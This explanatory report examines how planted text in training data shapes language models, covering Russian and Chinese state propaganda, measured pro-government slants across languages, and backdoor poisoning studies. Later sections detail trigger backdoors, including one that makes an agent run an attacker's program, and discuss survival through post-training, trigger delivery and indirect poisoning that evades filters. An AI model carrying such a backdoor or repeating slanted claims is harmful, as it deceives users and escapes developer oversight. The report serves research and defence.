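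Much of this difference remained after post-training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the added text chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained without it.

The documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, raising harmful choices from 45% to 51% and making no difference on the scenarios from other sources. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the harmful action less often than the one with no added text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a bad tendency more easily if the model has already learned to represent it clearly. However, some versions that received the bad examples only late in training stayed worse after post-training.

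The amount of text required depended heavily on timing. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading ten times as much throughout. After post-training, the model given the examples at the end chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. Unlike a developer, a government that publishes on the web can't choose when a model sees its text.

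A propagandist would also struggle to match the experiment's 1% share of the training text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 150 billion tokens, or 300 million articles of 500 tokens each. The experiment shows that post-training does not always erase what a model learned earlier, but its poison rate was a thousand times the lowest that Graf and colleagues tested.

Text that nobody had planted to influence models also had an effect. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most existing discussion of AI, without adding anything, the harmful choices fell from 45% to 31%. The filter flagged a lot of text, about 9% of the pretraining data.

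### When planted text meets contrary text

For most political subjects, a model will see both the planted claim and text that contradicts it. The simplest possibility is that the model reproduces the proportions in its training data. If *f* documents make the false claim and *t* documents make the true one, the probability of the false answer is then

*f* / (*f* + *t*)

A model that did better than this would be favouring the truth in some way.

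Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics, where the right answer is certain. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his software could have generated. A model that only copied the proportions in its training data would score 50%.

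When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct solutions, scoring 59.0%, while smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions, and the 86-million-weight model scored 48.8%. A different false rule was an exception. The correct solutions scored 55.6% against it, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

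This suggests that models partly filter out errors that contradict one another, but do so less well when the errors are consistent. If the same holds for news, one government-approved account repeated by forty outlets would be harder to filter out than forty independent mistakes. But the finding may not carry over to news, because school mathematics has strict rules that a model can learn and a disputed account of a battle does not.

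Models could also learn which sources to distrust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a model with 2.8 billion weights. They trained it on statements saying which famous person each invented alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as source names. Statements from one source always agreed with the rest of the training data about that person, and statements from the other never did.

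The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without indicating which were true. The model absorbed more from the source that had been right before. The difference was small but consistent, and it grew with model size. So ordinary training can teach a model to learn less from an unreliable source, without being designed to.

Propagandists could easily escape this kind of distrust. Extraction software often removes the outlet's name, so the writing style may be the model's only clue to the source. In one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tests, the model learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one, a result they could not explain. A model might therefore not discount text from a new website at all.

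Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. This made almost no difference to how well the model absorbed the claim. Consistency between the documents and a clear statement of the claim mattered much more. However, all the documents supported the claim, so the model had no chance to learn which sources were unreliable.

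Models distinguish between sources named in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model consistently chose the more trustworthy of several conflicting sources. A preference for governments and newspapers also gives little protection against state media, which can present itself as either.

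### From poison rates to numbers of articles

A small poison rate can still mean a large number of articles. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and a typical propaganda article has 500 tokens, a poison rate of 0.001% means 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles. Zhang and colleagues tested changes to a model's usual answers only at a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 30 million articles.

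The roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl contain 20 million tokens at 500 tokens each, or about 0.00013% of this corpus. That is 13% of the amount needed for the lowest rate, before any deduplication or filtering.

The network as a whole publishes much more. If the uncertain estimate of 3.6 million articles a year is right, its annual output is about 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of the corpus. But only part of that would get through crawling and filtering.

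The range of subjects on the Pravda sites is an even bigger obstacle. In each of Graf and colleagues' runs, all the planted text supported one company over one rival. The Pravda sites cover the whole day's news, so only a small part of their text supports any particular claim. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to teach a model one false claim. That is about 20 million tokens, the same amount as in the archived Pravda pages. If those pages covered 1,000 claims equally, each claim would get 40 articles.

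But the claims share a point of view. Forty thousand articles that all blame Ukraine or NATO might influence a model's general attitude, even if it learned none of the individual stories. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn a general tendency from many different stories, though at a far higher poison rate. None of the experiments described here planted political text with a shared slant. Other researchers have come closer to real propaganda by training a Llama model on Chinese state text.

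### Share of a topic or a language

A planted claim's share of the text on its subject may be a better measure of its influence than its share of the whole corpus. When a model is partway through a text about a dam, whether the next words describe the dam as safe or cracked depends mostly on training text about the same dam, and recipes and football reports have little influence.

Suppose 20 reliable articles in the corpus describe the dam as safe, and 60 distinct planted articles get through the filters and describe it as cracked. The planted articles contain 30,000 tokens, which is one part in 500 million of the corpus but 75% of its text about the dam. A model that reproduced these proportions in its answers would usually repeat the false claim.

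But if a million articles contradicted a claim about a major war, 60 planted ones would make up 0.006% of the text on the subject, and even 300,000 would make up only 23%. So the number of articles needed for a poison rate of 0.001% could be far more than necessary to change a model's answers on an obscure topic, yet too few to change them on a famous one.

This simple model probably understates how much text it takes to change answers on obscure topics. A language model may not reliably learn a fact from 60 short articles, whatever share of the text on the topic they make up. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents, although some of their claims had to override what the model already knew.

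DFRLab makes a similar point about the supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It notes that few non-Russian outlets wrote about the subject, so Russian articles could have a disproportionate influence on a model. Debunking usually comes after a false story has spread, and there may be little of it if the story seems too absurd to answer.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the answers became 4.8% more likely to be harmful, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone describes the attacks as selective because they targeted medical topics. The misinformation was therefore a much larger share of the text on those topics than of the whole corpus.

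The number of articles needed also depends on the language. About 8,000 articles of 500 tokens would make up 0.001% of the English text in TildeOpen's corpus, while about 200 would make up the same share of the Latvian text. Graf and colleagues warn that smaller languages may be easier to saturate with planted text, but they tested only English. A multilingual model might use what it has learned from English articles when it answers in Latvian, which would reduce the risk.

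### Number or proportion

Researchers have not settled whether changing a model's usual answers depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus. For backdoors, a roughly fixed number seems to be enough, about 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If the same is true of usual answers, a larger corpus would give no protection, but if share matters, a propagandist has to publish more each time developers collect more text.

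Graf and colleagues trained their larger models on more text, so a large model with a low poison rate could receive about as many planted tokens as a small model with a high one. The table gives a rough comparison of three such pairs, all with the "User" and "Assistant" labels. Shifts are in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (weights) | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
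|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before post-training, the two models in each of two pairs, out of three, shifted by similar amounts despite a tenfold difference in poison rate, which suggests that the number of planted tokens matters more than the rate. In the middle pair, the model with the higher rate shifted more. After post-training, the smaller model in every pair kept more of the shift. But the models in each pair also differ in size, and larger models may learn more from the same text, so the table cannot show whether the number or the rate matters more. A proper test would keep the model size and the planted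 text the same and change only the amount of other text.

In the largest model, 520,000 planted tokens, or about 1,000 news articles, shifted answers by 11 points before post-training. If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens, about 1,000 articles on one claim might do the same to a model with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. If it depends on their proportion of the corpus, the same shift would take 300,000 articles. The Hanover Institute published more than 1,000 articles in nine days, though not on a single claim.

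Whether the number or the proportion of planted texts matters more may also depend on the topic. Few web pages state outright that pilots prefer Airbus to Boeing, so little text may have directly contradicted the planted sentences in these experiments, even in the larger corpora. Many pages would contradict a false claim about a major war, and a larger corpus would usually contain more of them, so proportion probably matters more for such a claim. Collecting more of the web adds much less contrary text about an obscure dam, so a fixed number of articles might be enough however large the corpus becomes.

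## What Chinese state media has done to existing models

The best evidence that state text has already changed widely used models comes from China, where the Communist Party's propaganda office sends newspapers scripted articles to print. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text through six studies, from an open training corpus to the answers of ChatGPT and Claude. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional, because the government was trying to persuade people, not models. They acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, and base their conclusion on all six together.

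### State text in an open corpus

The researchers started with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripted or selected, regardless of which outlet printed it. One contains 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed on the central government's orders between 2012 and 2022. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The researchers then searched for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of cleaned and deduplicated text derived from Common Crawl.

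To compare two documents, the software breaks them into overlapping five-word sequences, as FineWeb's deduplication does. It then calculates their cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical text. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula is

*c* / √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *c* is the number they share. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two articles with 500 sequences each would match if they shared 100. A web page with 2,000 sequences would have to share 200 with a 500-sequence article.

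They chose this threshold after two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied the other or both had copied a third. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Most of the matching pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full, often because the page combined several unrelated texts.

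Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The rate was about the same among documents that mentioned football or the weather, but much higher for politics. It reached 24% among documents that mentioned a plenum of the party's Central Committee.

Documents that match state-coordinated text outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the same matching method to search the corpus for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles, a collection similar in size to the state-coordinated one. State-coordinated text still had about 12 times as many matches.

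Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a government site or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. The top site, a news outlet owned by the party's Beijing committee, supplied about 4,000 of the 3.1 million matching documents. The list of news sites is probably incomplete, but a developer who blocked every site on it would still keep most of the matching documents.

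The researchers attribute this spread mainly to people across the Chinese internet repeating standard official language. The 3.1 million matches are therefore not a count of planted articles, since a company notice that quoted official wording at length could also match. Official sites are in the raw material too. A 2025 study found 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains in Common Crawl, though this count doesn't measure how many pages came from each.

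### What commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised state text. They used a statistical method to pick 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the continuation into the real ending.

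Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases. They completed the general phrases at similar or lower rates. The researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, so these rates don't measure how much of Chinese state media the models had memorised.

Many of the state phrases are strings of official slogans, so a model might have guessed the endings. To check, Waight and colleagues looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million documents. The state phrases turned out to be harder to guess. About 44% of the general phrases had only one ending in the sample, compared with about 6% of the state phrases. (Many of the general phrases were legal disclaimers that websites copy from one another.)

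A model could still have learned a slogan from a foreign newspaper or an academic paper that quoted it. So the researchers tested three-sentence passages from scripted articles, and the models could complete some of those too. This makes it likely that the training data included whole state articles. But a model can recite a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government.

### Training a model on scripted news

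To find out whether state text changes answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions on different Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with none that resembled state-coordinated text

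Every version then received the same short chat training, mostly in English, and answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama model that had received only the chat training, and judged which was more favourable to China.

After 6,400 training examples, the model trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no difference). Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues needed a similar amount to teach a model one false claim.

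The other two versions also became more favourable, but less so. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. It suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese news. But the topic categories were broad, so the two sets of articles may still have differed in subject.

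The answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the difference. The original model answered yes, and so did the version trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

The 80% figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much, so a slightly more favourable answer counts the same as a complete reversal. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing two, scripted news again had the largest effect.

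Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean. Of the three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers should therefore be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

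### The same questions in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues first tested this prediction on GPT-3.5, in a preregistered experiment. They asked it 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, once in each language. They then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer had originally been in Chinese. The assistants judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

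The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more answers. For questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese-language answer 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

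The difference also appeared with questions from real people. The researchers collected 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public set of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

By the researchers' estimate, only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat were about politics. In a sample of 98 political conversations, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. Any slant in those essays and documents could therefore reach readers who had never asked a chatbot about politics.

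### Press freedom in 37 countries

The researchers next looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, a property they call language exclusivity. A government that controls the press in such a country influences much of the text in its language. Spanish would be a poor choice for this test because many countries produce text in it.

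They asked the same four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both English and the national language, and compared the answers with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government than the English ones did. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or the national-language answers were slightly less so.

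This pattern generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it doesn't come from some languages sounding more positive. The pattern held with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and with Chinese for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results. The differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

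### Other explanations

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways. The six freest in the sample are Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania. The six least free are India, Vietnam, Turkey, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Wealth, the amount of text online and how people write about their own country could each explain part of the pattern. The questions about the United States and China cannot rule out the last explanation, because writers may be proud of their own country without being positive about others.

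Ordinary patriotism could also explain some of the results for China. Even the Llama model trained on web pages that didn't resemble state media became more favourable, so scripted news is not the only cause. But scripted news had a larger effect, and Chinese national pride can't easily explain the warmer answers about Russia and North Korea. Chinese state media is a more natural explanation for those because it also defends other authoritarian governments. The two influences are hard to separate because censorship also affects what ordinary people write.

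The six studies also do not rule out that post-training taught the models to adapt to what they infer about a user. A chatbot might give a more favourable answer in Chinese because it infers that the user would probably prefer one. That would produce the same gap between languages even if state media had little influence during pretraining.

The Llama experiment avoids many of these problems because the researchers controlled the training text, but it was unlike commercial training. The researchers added the state text near the end of training, and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text, as the researchers warned in Good Authority, a political science publication. One of *Nature*'s reviewers also objected that the model received almost nothing but propaganda, whereas a commercial model receives it mixed with neutral and opposing text.

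Waight and colleagues replied that they had also tested unscripted news and general web text, and that chat training came after the state text. They pointed out that state-coordinated text makes up a large share of CulturaX's text about Chinese leaders and institutions. But even the highest share they found, 24%, is far below the 100% in the experiment's scripted-news corpus. Unlike the poison-rate experiments, theirs didn't test how the effect changes when other text dilutes the propaganda.

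Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, but translating the chat training into Chinese weakened the effect of the scripted news. Commercial developers train their assistants in many languages, so the effect in a finished product may be smaller than in the main experiment.

Chinese state text has therefore very likely influenced commercial models, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap between languages it explains. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the state text.

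### Results for newer models

The main audits used models that are now old, but the researchers have since repeated three of the studies on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on their project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They were recent when the paper came out in May 2026, but developers have since released newer models.

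One of the nine, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, had only a small gap, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of the comparisons. Its English answers were also very favourable to China, so the small gap is not evidence that the model is neutral. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. If state text has also shifted the English answers of American models, the gap between languages understates the text's influence on them.

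A government may achieve much more when it regulates the developer, as China does with DeepSeek. In an earlier comparison, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models also completed more of the state phrases. The increase is partly expected, since larger models memorise more, but some of it may come from a change in method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it, but reused the older models' original answers, which were given without this instruction. They also began to count a match anywhere in the answer, though they did this for both groups.

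The relationship with press freedom appeared again. In this test and the one about China, the researchers left out questions that a model had refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. If a model refuses mainly the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may give a misleading picture of it.

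A developer could close the gap without removing its cause, for example by having the software translate every question into English before the model answers it. Users would then get similar answers in every language, but any influence state text had on the English answers would remain.

### What makes an institution influential

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution is most likely to influence a model when it produces a large amount of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. China fits the first two conditions very well. It also passes the researchers' test of language exclusivity, because about 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live there.

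China's government can meet the first condition partly by removing other people's text. In the earlier example of 60 planted and 20 reliable articles about a dam, blocking publication of 15 reliable ones would raise the planted share from 75% to 92%. Without censorship, the government would need 240 planted articles to reach that share. Censorship works best before publication, because a crawler may copy a page before anyone deletes it.

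Consistent wording helps because models memorise repeated text more easily. Deduplication does not remove all of this repetition, since CulturaX still contained the 3.1 million matching documents afterwards.

The researchers tested the importance of language on a subject unrelated to propaganda, childhood vaccination schedules. They collected schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, when a child should receive a particular dose. Health ministries publish these schedules in large numbers and in standard wording, so they also meet the first two conditions.

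For countries whose schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the country's own schedule if few people elsewhere spoke the language. It did so an estimated 8% of the time where 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 16.8% where 98% did. But its most common answer in every language was the American schedule, which it gave 68.8% of the time. So official advice published in a country's own language usually wasn't enough to displace the American recommendation. The test was strict, since the question didn't name the country and the answer had to match to the month.

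These conditions suggest that a government trying to influence models would have the most success in its own language, where it already controls the newspapers, can silence critics and faces less competing text. This would most affect its own citizens and emigrants, some of whom may turn to a foreign chatbot because they distrust the state press.

The Chinese government would have a much harder time shaping language models in English, because it cannot delete what British and American newspapers have written. Like the Pravda network's operators and Israel's contractors, it can only add text.

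## Hidden triggers planted through training data

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. This makes a backdoor much harder to notice than a slant like the one Waight and colleagues measured, which anyone can notice by asking a chatbot about China in two languages. A backdoor could also do more damage than a slanted answer, especially in a model that writes software or runs commands on someone's computer. In experiments, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a very simple backdoor. These experiments tested how a model responds to a trigger, so they don't show that a few hundred propaganda articles could change its usual answers, although some people cite them as evidence of this.

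### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much planted text a backdoor needs, and reported the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in each training set, and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents three times.

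The planted documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. The text was visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

With 100 planted documents, the backdoor did not take hold at any size. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total was

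250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The planted text made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's data, a share more than 20 times as large. At the 0.1% poison rate that Zhang and colleagues used in most of their runs, the largest model would have received about 155,000 documents of this length.

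### Why the number stayed nearly constant

A larger training set could dilute the planted text, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects might cancel out. In charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the research, the two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125 planted documents and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

Ordinary text seems to have diluted the effect of the planted documents only weakly. In models with 600 million and 2 billion weights, a fourfold difference in the amount of ordinary text hardly changed how many planted documents the backdoor needed. This is probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. Each planted document makes the model more likely to produce gibberish after the trigger, and training on billions of tokens about football or chemistry does little to reverse that.

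Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor's success depends on how many separate times training adjusts the weights on planted text. They tested this with a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted samples. But when they packed many planted samples into the same batch, so that one adjustment covered them all, it took more of them to plant the backdoor.

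The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German from 50 to 90 planted examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, in which the success rate is

(2 / *n*)ᵏ, with *k* = 0.9ᵇ

where *n* is the total number of examples and *b* is the number of planted ones. As *b* grows, *k* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of planted examples needed by only about five. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

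Later training on clean text weakens a backdoor, but often slowly. After teaching the switch to German, the researchers continued pretraining for at least 1,700 batches without planted text. The success rate fell at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the planted samples. In one run, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

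If 250 documents were also enough for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about one part in 36 million of it. This is an extrapolation, because the largest training set in the experiment was nearly 60 times smaller.

### Why the result says little about propaganda

Some reports of the experiment overstate what it showed. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* said 250 corrupted files can make advanced models "collapse instantly", although it also explained that the models produce gibberish when triggered. The models wrote normally without the trigger. DFRLab applied the result to models' answers in general.

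The AI Security Institute's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, may have encouraged such readings. It mentions backdoors that leak sensitive data, but not that the one in the main experiment produced gibberish. Anthropic was more careful, describing the behaviour as low-stakes and saying it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more harmful behaviour or larger models.

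A rare trigger is much easier to teach a model than a contested claim because no other text competes with it. If nobody else uses a phrase, the planted documents are all of the text containing it, however large the corpus becomes. By contrast, 250 planted articles making a claim about a war are only 0.025% of the text on the subject if a million others contradict them.

Gibberish is also about the simplest thing a model can learn. Any nonsense will do, so the model doesn't have to learn a fact or keep a story consistent. Souly and colleagues distinguish most of the backdoors in earlier research, which only make a model's output collapse, from two more complex kinds, which insert security flaws into code or change the model's beliefs. The switch to German was more complex than gibberish, but it didn't require a change in the model's beliefs.

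Graf and colleagues' experiments with brands give a rough idea of the difference. About 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 here, shifted their largest model's preferences by only 11 percentage points, even before post-training.

### Behaviour worth planting

A state has little use for a chatbot that produces gibberish. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on websites to make models unusable when they retrieve those pages, but a site owner who wants to keep chatbots away can usually block them. An intelligence service would gain more from a model that leaked data, wrote insecure code or ran a program the attacker chose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the gibberish result doesn't by itself prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing routine in a leading model.

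Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest agent issued such a command in about half of its attempts at test requests containing the trigger. Given 32 attempts at each request, it did so at least once for 92.7% of them. It behaved normally on ordinary requests, and its scores on standard tests did not reveal the backdoor.

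That poison rate equals roughly 500,000 short documents. When the researchers planted only 250, the backdoor failed completely at all three sizes. With 2,500 documents and a less effective kind of trigger, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. A rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would mean 15 billion planted tokens, about eight times the Pravda network's estimated yearly output.

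Nobody has shown that a fixed number of documents is enough to plant this kind of behaviour regardless of model size. Hu and colleagues also planted 50,000 documents at each model size, while training the larger models on more ordinary text. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the paper differed widely, so these results neither confirm nor refute that the number of documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes.

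*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights to secretly call an outside tool. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. No attempt with fewer than 750 examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed fewer than 100 to learn the switch to German. The models and methods differed, but the comparison suggests that more complex behaviour takes more examples.

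Larger models may be easier to backdoor. At a fixed poison rate of 0.1%, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from poisoned data, although the Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. The largest model in the pretraining experiments described here had 13 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models.

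### Surviving post-training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a smaller test, they took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model, and 100 examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

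This test was easy for the defender because the extra training taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' post-training taught the agents to use a command line and avoid harmful answers, but didn't specifically contradict the backdoor. This post-training had almost no effect on the strongest version of the backdoor, which succeeded for 92.0% of requests after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

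Other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but the one that made models comply with harmful requests did not, probably because safety training teaches models to refuse such requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean pairs of better and worse answers disabled a backdoor planted in examples of refusals. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a reasoning model still worked more than half the time after further training on mathematics, and that training also made the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

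A backdoor would therefore be most likely to survive if it involved behaviour that developers don't think to train against. But commercial post-training is longer and more varied than it was in these experiments. Many developers also train on selected high-quality text after pretraining, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive that.

### Delivering the trigger

The trigger also has to reach the deployed model. An attacker who types it into a public chatbot affects only their own conversation. To affect someone else, they have to put it in something the victim's system will read, such as a web page. This is easier with an agent that browses the web or reads incoming messages than with a chatbot that receives only the user's question.

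Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor used as its trigger ordinary text that could appear in a targeted organisation's own requests, so the attacker wouldn't have to deliver it. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to deliver, the largest agent issued the command for only 10.5% of requests.

Getting people to set off the trigger is a bigger obstacle for a propagandist who wants to reach millions. The trigger would have to be something they already type, such as a politician's name, but the planted text would then again have to compete with all the ordinary web text containing that name. Rare triggers are easier to teach, but the public is unlikely to type them. Souly and colleagues mention that a trigger could instead be a style of writing shared by a particular social group, but they did not test this.

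### Getting past the filters, and indirect poisoning

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. An outsider would first have to get them through crawling and filtering, and a quality classifier would probably reject pages full of gibberish. Getting 250 documents in through comment sections would take about 190,000 attempts, according to the estimate based on Graf and colleagues' figures. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited more by access to the training data than by the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

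A developer could also search the corpus for suspicious phrases, but indirect poisoning would defeat that search because the planted text contains neither the complete trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. Bouaziz and colleagues demonstrated the method in *Winter Soldier* as a way for dataset owners to check whether someone had trained a model on their data. They used a computer to find passages that would change a model's weights in much the same way as training on a secret prompt and response. Models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights then learned the secret pairing from these passages, which made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens.

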